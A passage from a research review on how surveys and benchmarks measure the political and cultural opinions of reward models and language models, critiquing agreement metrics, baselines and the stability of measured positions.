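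The result changed when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to estimate what percentage of Americans would choose each option. The post-trained versions were generally more accurate than the base models. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on this task, was the most accurate, at about 0.92. Post-training therefore doesn't erase information about what the public thinks, even when the model's own answers no longer vary as the public's do.

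Whether post-training helps also depends on how divided people are. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of survey and behavioural data. In 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning improved predictions on questions where most people gave the same answer and worsened them where people were most evenly split. *SimBench* took the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the comparison does not separate the effect of tuning from the effect of how the predictions were obtained.

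In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar narrowing. They trained base models on mixtures of the majority Democratic and majority Republican answers to survey questions where the two differed. When either party's answers made up most of the mixture, the trained models gave those answers even more often than they appeared in the training data. This held for all five training sequences they tried, on questions that the training data covered. Letting the models reason before answering greatly reduced the exaggeration. These experiments tested models that write answers, so a reward model trained on an uneven mixture may not exaggerate it in the same way.

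The relative shift towards educated and well-off people also appears in current chatbots, at least in Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put European Social Survey questions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people. On average, the models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from those of religious people, especially Muslims. The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the models was 0.04 higher for people who found it easiest to live on their household income than for those who found it hardest.

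### Seven reward models

Elle applied the agreement score to seven open reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Three came from the open-source project OpenAssistant, and the others were Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling and UltraRM. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results are for reward models that are now more than two years old.

The study used two sources of human opinion, OpinionQA and PRISM. From OpinionQA, it used the 493 questions with ordered options, for which Elle used the Wasserstein distance. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback on language models' answers. The PRISM answers have no natural order, so Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance for them. The table shows each model's agreement with the PRISM respondents as a whole.

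| Reward model | Agreement with PRISM respondents |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 7B | 0.930 |
| Starling | 0.893 |
| UltraRM | 0.887 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.853 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1B | 0.833 |
| LLM-Blender | 0.809 |
| Beaver | 0.732 |

On OpinionQA too, the scores varied more between reward models than between groups. The table gives little support to Elle's suggestion that more capable models might agree more closely with people. UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender did best on the BBQ stereotype questions, but all three scored below Pythia 7B on OpinionQA. Even a score of 0.930 may require very little insight into what people prefer. On a two-option question, a model that splits its shares evenly has a Jensen-Shannon agreement of about 0.93 with a group that splits 58 to 42.

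Relative agreement was more consistent across models. Elle ranked the 60 OpinionQA groups by their agreement with each reward model. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and people who named a party other than the main ones also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

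A Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings resemble one another more than they would by chance, gave a statistic of 295.7 and a p-value below 0.001. With seven models and 60 groups, that statistic is mathematically equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.67, so it isn't separate evidence from the correlation. Elle reports the same statistic for PRISM, which has different respondents and questions, so the PRISM figure is probably a mistake.

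The consistency varied a lot by trait. The rank correlation was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party and 0.80 for age, but only 0.45 for region, 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. Elle's headline finding concerns region and education. The evidence that the reward models all favour Southerners or people who left school early is therefore weaker than the evidence that they rank income groups in a similar order.

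Elle argues that relative agreement matters most because training a language model depends on how a reward model ranks answers. But relative agreement ranks groups of people, not answers, so two reward models can put the 60 groups in the same order and still prefer different answers to many questions. A group can also come first by a margin too small to matter.

### A model with no opinion can seem to favour a group

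The agreement score has a weakness that could produce much of this pattern. For example, two groups might answer a question with four ordered options. The divided group's answers split 25/30/25/20, and the decided group's split 70/20/7/3. The next table shows how closely three imaginary models agree with each group, using the Wasserstein distance.

| Model's shares | Agreement with the divided group | Agreement with the decided group |
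|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.967 | 0.643 |
| 40/30/20/10 | 0.867 | 0.810 |
| 97/1/1/1 | 0.553 | 0.877 |

The model with equal shares encodes no opinion, yet it seems to represent the divided group almost perfectly and the decided group badly. For the divided group, the running totals of the shares are 25%, 55% and 80%, compared with 25%, 50% and 75% for the model. The differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.033. For the decided group, the totals are 70%, 90% and 97%, the differences add up to 1.07, and the distance is 0.357. The Jensen-Shannon distance has the same problem, giving agreement scores of 0.940 for the divided group and 0.562 for the decided group.

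The model with shares of 40/30/20/10 ranks the options in the same order as the decided group, but still has a higher agreement score with the divided group. The problem therefore affects models with mildly uneven shares as well as those with equal shares. Reward models that give the options similar scores are particularly at risk, because the softmax converts similar scores into nearly equal shares.

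*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 language models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to cancel this out, the base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but GPT-4's answers were closer to the real census answers than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

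Models seemed closest to the groups whose answers were nearest to an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same tendency on the Pew questions from OpinionQA. People with low incomes had the most evenly spread answers of any income group, as did moderates among ideological groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. The base models had seemed to represent these groups best. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom all the models had seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers of any age or marital group. Only three models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, didn't follow the pattern before the correction for option order.

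Elle's reward models also ranked people with low incomes high and people with extreme political views low, as a model with no opinion probably would. If the scores mostly measure how evenly each group's answers are spread, every reward model will produce much the same ranking, whatever its training data. The similar rankings across the seven models could therefore come from the survey respondents' answers rather than from a bias the models share.

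This may explain Elle's pattern, but nobody has shown that it does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied language models choosing between letters, whereas Elle scored the text of each option. The seven reward models also differed a good deal in absolute agreement, so they can't all have given nearly equal shares. The low rank correlations for education and ethnicity suggest that something besides the groups' own answers affected the order.

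A researcher could check this using only the survey data, by calculating the agreement of an even split with each of the 60 groups on the same 493 questions and comparing the resulting order of groups with the order from the reward models. If the two orders were nearly the same, Elle's results would be little evidence of whose opinions the models encode. If Southerners ranked much higher with the reward models than with the even split, the case for a real preference would be much stronger.

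Grief-Albert and colleagues included an even split in their tests. On the 59 economic questions, its agreement was about 0.83 with Republicans and 0.76 with Democrats, so a model with no economic opinions would have seemed to lean Republican by 0.07. Every base model that Santurkar and colleagues tested had a gap less than half that size between very conservative and very liberal people, though they used a broader set of questions. An even split was also slightly closer to people with high incomes than to the public as a whole, whereas on OpinionQA people with low incomes had the most evenly spread answers. The baseline depends on the questions, so researchers have to calculate it for each set.

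The even split is also a test of absolute agreement. With the American public as a whole, it scored about 0.82 on those questions, which was better than two of the three post-trained models. Hu and colleagues build this comparison into their measure:

$$S = 100 \left( 1 - \frac{T(P, Q)}{T(P, U)} \right)$$

$P$ is the distribution of human answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ is an even split. $T$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares for each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. When people split almost evenly, $T(P, U)$ is close to zero and dividing by it makes the score unstable, so the divisor is the average of $T(P, U)$ over the whole dataset. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

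A still simpler correction is to subtract the even split's agreement from the model's. In the example, the model with shares of 40/30/20/10 is 0.167 above the even split for the decided group and 0.100 below it for the divided group, so it now seems closer to the group with the same ranking of the options. But this correction favours decided groups, because no model can do much better than an even split for a group that is evenly split.

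Models with very uneven shares need another baseline. The model with shares of 97/1/1/1 can't match a divided group, whichever option it favours. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from people grew as people's answers became more varied. The same effect may have contributed to the shift that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. If liberals gave less varied answers than conservatives, a model that became more certain could move closer to liberals relative to conservatives, provided it usually favoured the answers liberals did. A suitable baseline would keep the model's shares but assign them to the options at random. The shuffled model would be as certain as the original, so any agreement beyond its score would have to come from which options the original favours.

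Comparing a model with individuals creates a similar problem at the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues measured how far each model's most common answer was from each person's. On a five-point scale, the middle answer is never more than two points from anyone's, so under their formula it scores at least 0.6 with every respondent. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, and the two highest belonged to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the middle answer. The researchers calculated the score for a model that always chose the middle answer and checked how extreme each group's answers were. They concluded that middle answers didn't explain their main findings, though they may have contributed to the results for those two models.

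### What a group average hides

Suppose half of a population wants higher taxes and half wants legal abortion. These might be the same people, or the two views might be unrelated. OpinionQA treats each question separately, so a model would get the same agreement score in both cases. But in the first case the population consists of two political camps, and a reward model that favours one camp's answers on every question is very different from one that mixes the two camps' answers.

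A model can also closely match the distribution of a group's answers without predicting its members' individual answers well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared language models with respondents to surveys including the American General Social Survey. When asked for the distribution of a group's answers, the models came very close, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023. But they predicted individuals' answers no better than simple statistical methods did, and usually worse.

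Group labels leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict how closely each person agreed with a model from that person's country and 15 social traits, including age, education, income and religion. These explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model. Even if a reward model is closer on average to the views of people with less education, many of them will still disagree with it and many graduates will agree with it.

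Southerners, people with low incomes and people with less education are also overlapping groups, but each ranking in Elle's results covers one trait at a time. A reward model that agreed with poorer people for some reason connected with income could therefore seem to favour the South. Separating these explanations would require comparing, for example, Southerners and Northerners with the same income and education.

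Chance also affects measured agreement with small groups. In a poll of 5,000 people, a religion that makes up 1% of the population has about 50 respondents, so a share whose true value is 25% will often come out as 19% or 31%. If the group's members were evenly divided among four answers, their measured answers might be 31/19/28/22, and the agreement of an even split with the group would fall from 1 to 0.97. That drop is larger than the gap between davinci's agreement with the poorest and the richest respondents. Averaging over more questions wouldn't remove it, because in this case random errors always increase the distance. Some of the religious groups that ranked low with Elle's reward models may have done so partly because their samples were small.

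An average over all questions can hide differences between topics. Santurkar and colleagues divided OpinionQA into 23 broad topics and checked how often the group closest to a model on a topic was also the closest overall. Across all the traits, this was true for 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-003, which was closest to liberals overall, was closest to conservatives on religion.

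## Agreement with countries and cultures

OpinionQA covers only Americans, but people in Jordan, Japan and Brazil use the same chatbots. Researchers who look beyond the United States usually call their subject cultural alignment, a term that covers several things. It can mean that a reward model's scores predict how people in a country would choose on contested questions. It can also mean that the scores favor correct answers about the country's customs, such as what a guest should do before entering a Japanese home, or that an answer gets about the same score in Arabic as in English.

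A reward model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could represent the fact that religion matters a great deal to most Nigerians and still score a secular answer higher. Consistency across languages can even conflict with sharing each group's opinions. If people who write in Arabic and people who write in English disagree about divorce, a reward model that predicted both groups' choices correctly would have to score the same answer differently in the two languages.

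For *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) had students write 327 questions that anyone raised in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was. The questions didn't name the country. Llama 70B, a general language model, answered 26% correctly, and 63% when a system prompt specified a Portuguese context. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese, answered 40% correctly without the system prompt and 61% with it. The fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's default country more than its knowledge of Portugal. The system prompt raised the scores of all seven models tested, by 20 to 42 percentage points. None of them was a reward model, but a trained reward model's scores also depend on a default country when the user's prompt doesn't name one.

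Branco and colleagues reject opinion surveys as a measure of culture. They point out that people of every education level in Portugal love fado music, so statistics by class and education miss what the Portuguese regard as their own. This is a good reason not to use surveys to test knowledge of customs. But surveys are still the best evidence of people's views on issues such as abortion, which can't be inferred from a love of fado.

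### GlobalOpinionQA and the shift towards American answers

GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers at Anthropic released in 2023, is used to compare a model's opinions with those of people in different countries, as OpinionQA is for American groups. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from cross-national surveys on subjects such as politics, technology, religion and race, with the share of people in each country who chose each option. It covers more than 100 countries, but pollsters asked most of the questions in only a few of them. Averaging agreement over the whole set would therefore score Jordan and Germany on different questions.

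Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared countries on the same 245 questions. They took the country with the most data from each of seven regions (the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia) and kept only the questions that all seven had answered. They measured agreement as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, then subtracted agreement with each country from agreement with the United States.

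The nine language models were two base models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2 and Mistral), three instruction-tuned versions of these, and four chat models that had also received preference training. They are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2 was to American answers than to those of three other countries.

| Country | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
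|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models all followed similar trends, starting out closer to Nigeria than to the United States and ending up closer to the United States. The preferences came from people for Llama 2 Chat and from GPT-4 for the other three chat models, so the shift doesn't depend on human raters. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed relative to agreement with the United States.

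These figures show only relative agreement, so the models may have moved away from Jordanians without moving towards Americans. The even-split problem from the previous section may also affect the figures. If Nigerians were more divided than Americans on these 245 questions, the crossover could happen because training made the models' answers more certain, even if they still favoured the same answers. The stable gaps for Germany, Australia and Brazil are some evidence against this explanation, unless people in those countries are about as divided as Americans.

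### How ten survey items become two coordinates

The cultural map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, plots each country as a point on a chart. Its data come from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in more than 100 countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put more weight on quality of life, tolerance and taking part in politics. Each axis is based mainly on five survey items.

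| Traditional or secular | Survival or self-expression |
|---|---|
| How important God is in one's life | Whether security or having a say should come first |
| Whether children should learn obedience or independence | How happy one is |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Whether homosexuality is justifiable |
| How proud one is of one's nationality | Whether one has signed a petition |
| Whether more respect for authority would be good | Whether most people can be trusted |

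The items have different scales, so the first step is to express each answer as a distance from the average. For person $i$ and item $j$,

$$z_{ij} = s_j \, \frac{x_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad T_i = \sum_j w_j \, z_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation over all respondents. The sign $s_j$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a higher value always means, for example, a more secular answer. If the importance of God has a mean of 8 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, someone who answers 2 is two standard deviations on the secular side. The weights $w_j$ come from factor analysis, which gives more weight to items whose answers tend to vary together. The sum $T_i$ is the person's coordinate on that axis, and a country's coordinate is the average over its respondents.

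Zero on such a scale marks the average respondent, not a neutral position. So a country counts as secular if its people are more secular than that average, even if most of them believe in God.

The map also discards a lot of information. Two people can have the same coordinate even if one accepts abortion and wants more respect for authority and the other holds the opposite view on both. The two axes account for 70 to 75% of the variation between countries, but this figure does not measure variation between people in the same country.

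The axes are also not independent for individuals. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each axis at zero and sorted about 94,000 respondents into four quadrants. They classed 41% as traditional with survival values and 29% as secular with self-expression values, leaving 30% in the two mixed quadrants. If the axes were unrelated, about 31% would have been traditional with survival values.

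### Secular answers by default

Ghate and colleagues built EVALUESTEER mainly to test whether a description of the user changes a model's choices, but they also recorded the models' choices without a description, which reflect their default opinions. They matched each of the ten items to an opening prompt from the PRISM conversations. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each prompt, each implicitly taking one side, and rewrote both in different styles. This let the researchers compare the two sides while keeping length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth the same.

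Researchers tested two trained reward models from Skywork and four LLM judges: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All six largely favoured replies in which God is unimportant, national pride is low, authority needs no extra respect, and quality of life comes before security. On the map, the models fell clearly on the secular side and moderately on the self-expression side. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether to trust other people.

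The result for self-expression is less coherent than it looks on the map. The models also moderately preferred replies reflecting low life satisfaction and little political participation, both of which count towards survival values, so their position combines items that point in opposite directions. It is unclear what a preference for low life satisfaction means in a reward model, since a chatbot's reply isn't a report on its own life.

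The secular result is more consistent, but it is based on little text. Each survey item has one prompt and one pair of stances, so the finding about God comes from a single conversation in many stylistic versions. Another prompt about religion might have given a different result. Ghate and colleagues also acknowledge that the less fitting reply is sometimes just more neutral, not opposed, for example on abortion. If a model compares a devout reply with a neutral one, it may choose the neutral one because its training favoured chatbots that don't take sides, which would look like secularism on the map.

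Distances on the map are harder to interpret than directions, because a person's coordinate comes from graded survey answers, while a model's comes from how often it picked one of two replies. The map therefore shows that the models lean towards secular answers, but not that they are as secular as a country such as Sweden. The six models are also not fully independent evidence, because the two Skywork reward models started from Llama and Qwen models, the same families as two of the judges. Still, the secular lean fits Wightman and colleagues' finding that, in Europe, current chatbots were further from religious people than from others.

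### Choosing the right answer for a culture

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested something closer to knowledge than opinion. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts covering everyday customs, values, idioms and safety (here, toxic content). It defines its ten cultures by language, so "English" combines the United States and Britain, "Spanish" combines Spain and Mexico, and "Arabic" combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

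For each prompt, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one appropriate reply out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers had strong language models write the appropriate replies using a reference text about the culture, and the wrong replies using a text about a different culture. A wrong reply about Chinese families might therefore accurately describe American ones.

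The questions on values come from the World Values Survey. To choose correctly, a model has to recognise which view is typical of a country, and the format allows only one, so a Chinese person who answered with a minority view would be marked wrong. An LLM judge can recognise a typical view without favouring it, but a trained reward model favours whichever view it scores highest. If it scores the typical Chinese view highest whenever the prompt is in Chinese, it will also push a policy towards that view in Chinese conversations.

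The table gives the accuracy of the two best LLM judges and of two strong trained reward models, in per cent.

| Model | Type | All ten languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | LLM judge | 76.5 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 75.9 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | trained reward model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | trained reward model | 71.0 | 77.5 | 66.9 |

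LLM judges took seven of the top ten places, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their stronger language and reasoning abilities. But the judges' prompt told them to assess each reply's cultural awareness and included a slot for the culture's name, while the trained reward models had no such instruction. Since naming Portugal added at least 20 points in the experiment by Branco and colleagues, the instruction alone could account for a lead of a few points. The trained reward models did better than the judges in English, where a hint would probably help least because English-speaking countries are the likely default. Zhang and colleagues explain this exception differently. They found that the English idiom questions had several good replies that differed only subtly, and the judges failed to tell them apart.

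All the models did well on safety, with most scores around 80%. Values was the hardest domain, and results there varied most between cultures. Some of this difficulty may come from the questions. Students who checked a sample of the benchmark agreed with one another on only 72% of the replies that were supposed to be appropriate, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which changes to a reply affect its score, using 300 prompts about customs in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In one version of a reply, they changed the substance, for instance by saying that Chinese people value individualism instead of collectivism. In others, they removed the word "Chinese", rephrased the text or translated it. Of five trained reward models, the strongest changed its scores most when the substance changed, while the other four changed theirs more after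 the superficial edits. A weaker reward model may therefore give a reply about Chinese life a high score more because of the word "Chinese" than because of the content.

### Consistency across languages

To measure consistency, Zhang and colleagues translated replies into all ten languages while leaving the prompt in its original language. They compared each translation's score with the score of the reply in the prompt's own language, using the formula

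$$\text{consistency} = e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $k$ is a constant that sets how quickly consistency falls. A result of 1 means that the language made no difference. The more accurate reward models were generally more consistent, but none was even-handed between languages. The strongest was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while two others favoured English.

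The formula has the scale problem described earlier. With $k = 1$, a score difference of 0.03 gives a consistency of 0.97 and a difference of 3.5 gives 0.03. A reward model whose scores barely vary would therefore appear almost perfectly consistent, even if changing the language completely reordered its preferences.

A low score for a Spanish reply to a Chinese question may also not be a fault, since most people who ask in Chinese want an answer in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that some users need replies in another language, but a reward model can't identify those users unless the prompt includes that information.

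The consistency experiment used only questions about customs, so it doesn't show whether the opinions in a reward model change with the language. A more useful test for opinions would translate the prompt as well as the replies and check whether a reward model that prefers the secular reply in English still prefers it in Arabic.

### Which questions engage cultural values

The studies so far took their questions from existing surveys or matched them to survey items. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked members of four cultures which questions involve their values. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

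They began with questions from chatbot logs and earlier datasets. GPT-5.2 removed questions that facts could settle and questions where the stance was already fixed and only the wording of the reply remained open. It then removed situations that people rarely face. Further checks kept questions where simulated members of different cultures gave different priorities and where a change of priorities could change the advice. Finally, participants answered a question only if they rated it at least 4 for its importance to their culture's values, for how differently other cultures would judge it, and for how likely it was to arise in real life.

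More than 6,000 selections passed. In all four countries, family, education, work and personal life choices were among the most common topics, while religion, the environment, and arts and traditions were less common. Singaporeans chose religion only about 2 percentage points more often than the four-country average. God, national pride and abortion are prominent on the cultural map, and none of its ten items is about work or schooling. A reward model's position on the map may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would serve a Korean user who wants advice about an employer.

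Survey answers were also weak predictors of what the same people would put first in a concrete case. Each participant filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. Yao and colleagues used the answers to predict which of two values the person would rank higher in a particular situation, and the predictions were right about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A language model translated the participants' own wording into the ten values, and any errors it made would have pulled the result towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the topic, which no single profile could capture. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but well below it in questions about personal life choices.

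A reward model might therefore match a country's survey answers exactly and still prefer advice that people there would not. Re3Culture uses a different questionnaire from the one behind the cultural map, so the 53% doesn't apply directly to the map, but the map's items are just as abstract.

National averages hide other differences. On the same questionnaire, the typical difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Participants also answered once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. In nearly all the cultures, language models told to answer as community members came closer to the expected answers than to the personal ones. A model can therefore seem to match a country's opinions when it has only learned what people there think their community expects.

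Yao and colleagues also examined why people in PRISM said they preferred one reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. The share mentioning values was no higher when the two replies differed most in the values they expressed. People don't always state, or know, what swayed them, so values probably influenced more choices than this. But such preference data still provide only weak evidence about values, and a reward model could come to favor secular or religious replies because of other qualities they tend to have.

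### Why the findings point in different directions

The models that Ghate and colleagues tested lean secular, and those that Fulay and colleagues tested lean left. Elle's seven reward models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Southerners are on average more religious and conservative than other Americans, so these results seem to conflict.

The contradiction is partly superficial. Elle's models also agreed relatively well with people on low incomes, many of whom favour left-wing economic policies, and relatively badly with some religious groups. But this does not explain why a secular model would agree most with people in the South.

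The findings may differ because the studies used different models. None of the six models in EVALUESTEER is among Elle's seven, and four of the six are LLM judges. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Fulay and colleagues, like Elle, tested open reward models available in 2024 and still found that they leaned left.

The studies also used different answer formats. Fulay and colleagues scored full statements and Ghate and colleagues scored full replies, whereas Elle scored bare survey options. Ryan and colleagues considered reward models poorly suited to multiple-choice questions because the answers are so short. They used whole sentences to test the Starling reward model, one of the seven models Elle tested with bare options.

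More basically, Elle measured agreement with groups of people, while the other two studies measured which way a model leans. When a model scores the answers almost equally, it can lean toward one answer yet agree more with a group that mostly chose the other. Suppose a reward model gives the secular answer to a question a 55% share, and 85% of graduates and 40% of Southerners choose that answer. The model leans secular, but its agreement is 0.70 with the graduates and 0.85 with the Southerners, most of whom chose the religious answer.

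CARB offers some indirect evidence that this happened. Zhang and colleagues ranked 20 trained reward models by CARB score, and three OpenAssistant models, apparently the same three that Elle tested, came last. One of them, Pythia 7B, had the highest agreement with the PRISM respondents. A model that rarely picks the appropriate reply but agrees closely with a mixed population probably gives the options similar scores. The other four models in Elle's study may be different, and nobody has published the spread of their scores on the survey questions.

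The secular and left-wing findings share a weakness because OpenAI models wrote the competing texts in both studies. If those models write more persuasively for the secular or left-leaning side, reward models would favour that side for its writing, so the two results support each other less than they seem to. They are still better evidence than the Southern result, because both studies compared texts like those that reward models score in training, and because Elle's models didn't rank American regions in a very similar order. Rewriting the OpinionQA options as full replies and scoring them with Elle's seven models would show whether the models are still close to the South when the format changes.

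## Whether the measured opinions are stable

Elle's finding about the American South comes from one way of presenting survey questions. It supports the claim that a reward model shares Southerners' views only if three premises hold. The model's answers must stay similar when the format changes. They must also predict its answers on other topics and its behavior in ordinary use, which means open-ended writing for a chatbot and scoring whole replies for a reward model. Researchers have mostly tested these premises on language models that write answers, so their results apply only partly to reward models.

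### Changing the format

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected to forcing models to choose an answer. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, but no neutral option. The test places people on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian). Of 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test, 10 had instructed the models to pick an option.

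Without that instruction, even the most compliant of ten models gave a valid answer to only 76% of the propositions, and four models gave none at all. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Röttger and colleagues then tried stronger instructions, one of which warned that the user's grandmother would otherwise die. Some models complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering when the prompt mentioned such consequences. If a model takes a side only when pushed this way, its choice is poor evidence of a default opinion.

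Small changes in wording also affected the models' answers. Across ten near-identical versions of the opening question, Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. Each model's two most distant positions were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart, though both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They identified three assumptions in research on cultural alignment. Stability means the result doesn't depend on how the test is designed. Extrapolability means agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means a prompt can make a model take a particular culture's point of view.

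Each model was tested for stability on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the step between neighbouring options. The format changes often had an effect larger than this standard deviation.

They also looked for preferences that models might reveal without being asked directly about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The five models compared two letters or rated each alone, used scales with four, five or six points, gave reasons first or didn't, and took the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. Of the 24 combinations of a changed condition and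 a cultural dimension, 13 showed a shift significant at the 1% level. The largest effect, 0.770, came from asking for reasons before the rating, on the dimension of long-term versus short-term orientation.

These effect sizes should be read with caution because of how Khan and colleagues calculate them. For two conditions, they use $|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$, where $\mu$ is a condition's average rating and $w$ its share of the sample. With equal samples, this is half the real difference, and with unequal samples it can be above zero even when the averages are identical. The significance tests are a better guide because they keep the sample sizes fixed. Some of the changes could also reasonably alter a person's judgment, since a career coach and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter. Reversing the order of survey options is a cleaner test because it gives no such reason to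 answer differently.

Khan and colleagues also showed that a forced choice can produce a preference. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again favoured some of 11 countries over others when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no middle option. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison, so the ranking of countries depended on the scale. The model may still have a leaning, because developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available.

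### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on this instability for the ten items of the cultural map. They gave 12 models 30 versions of the system prompt, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds. For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

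$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ are the standard deviations of the model's answers over the ten repeats and the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. If these are 0.4, 1.2 and 2, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

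The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%) and above 2 for 14 of them. Three further pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so neither model had a position on the map. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The table gives the results for the five questions behind the map's traditional-secular axis.

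| Item | Median ratio | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience or independence in children | 0.00 | 25% |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 42% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% |
| Abortion | 1.38 | 55% |

Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by no more than 0.11. Survey wording also mattered. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid a refusal by AceGPT, and the median ratio for that item was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own question about how important God is.

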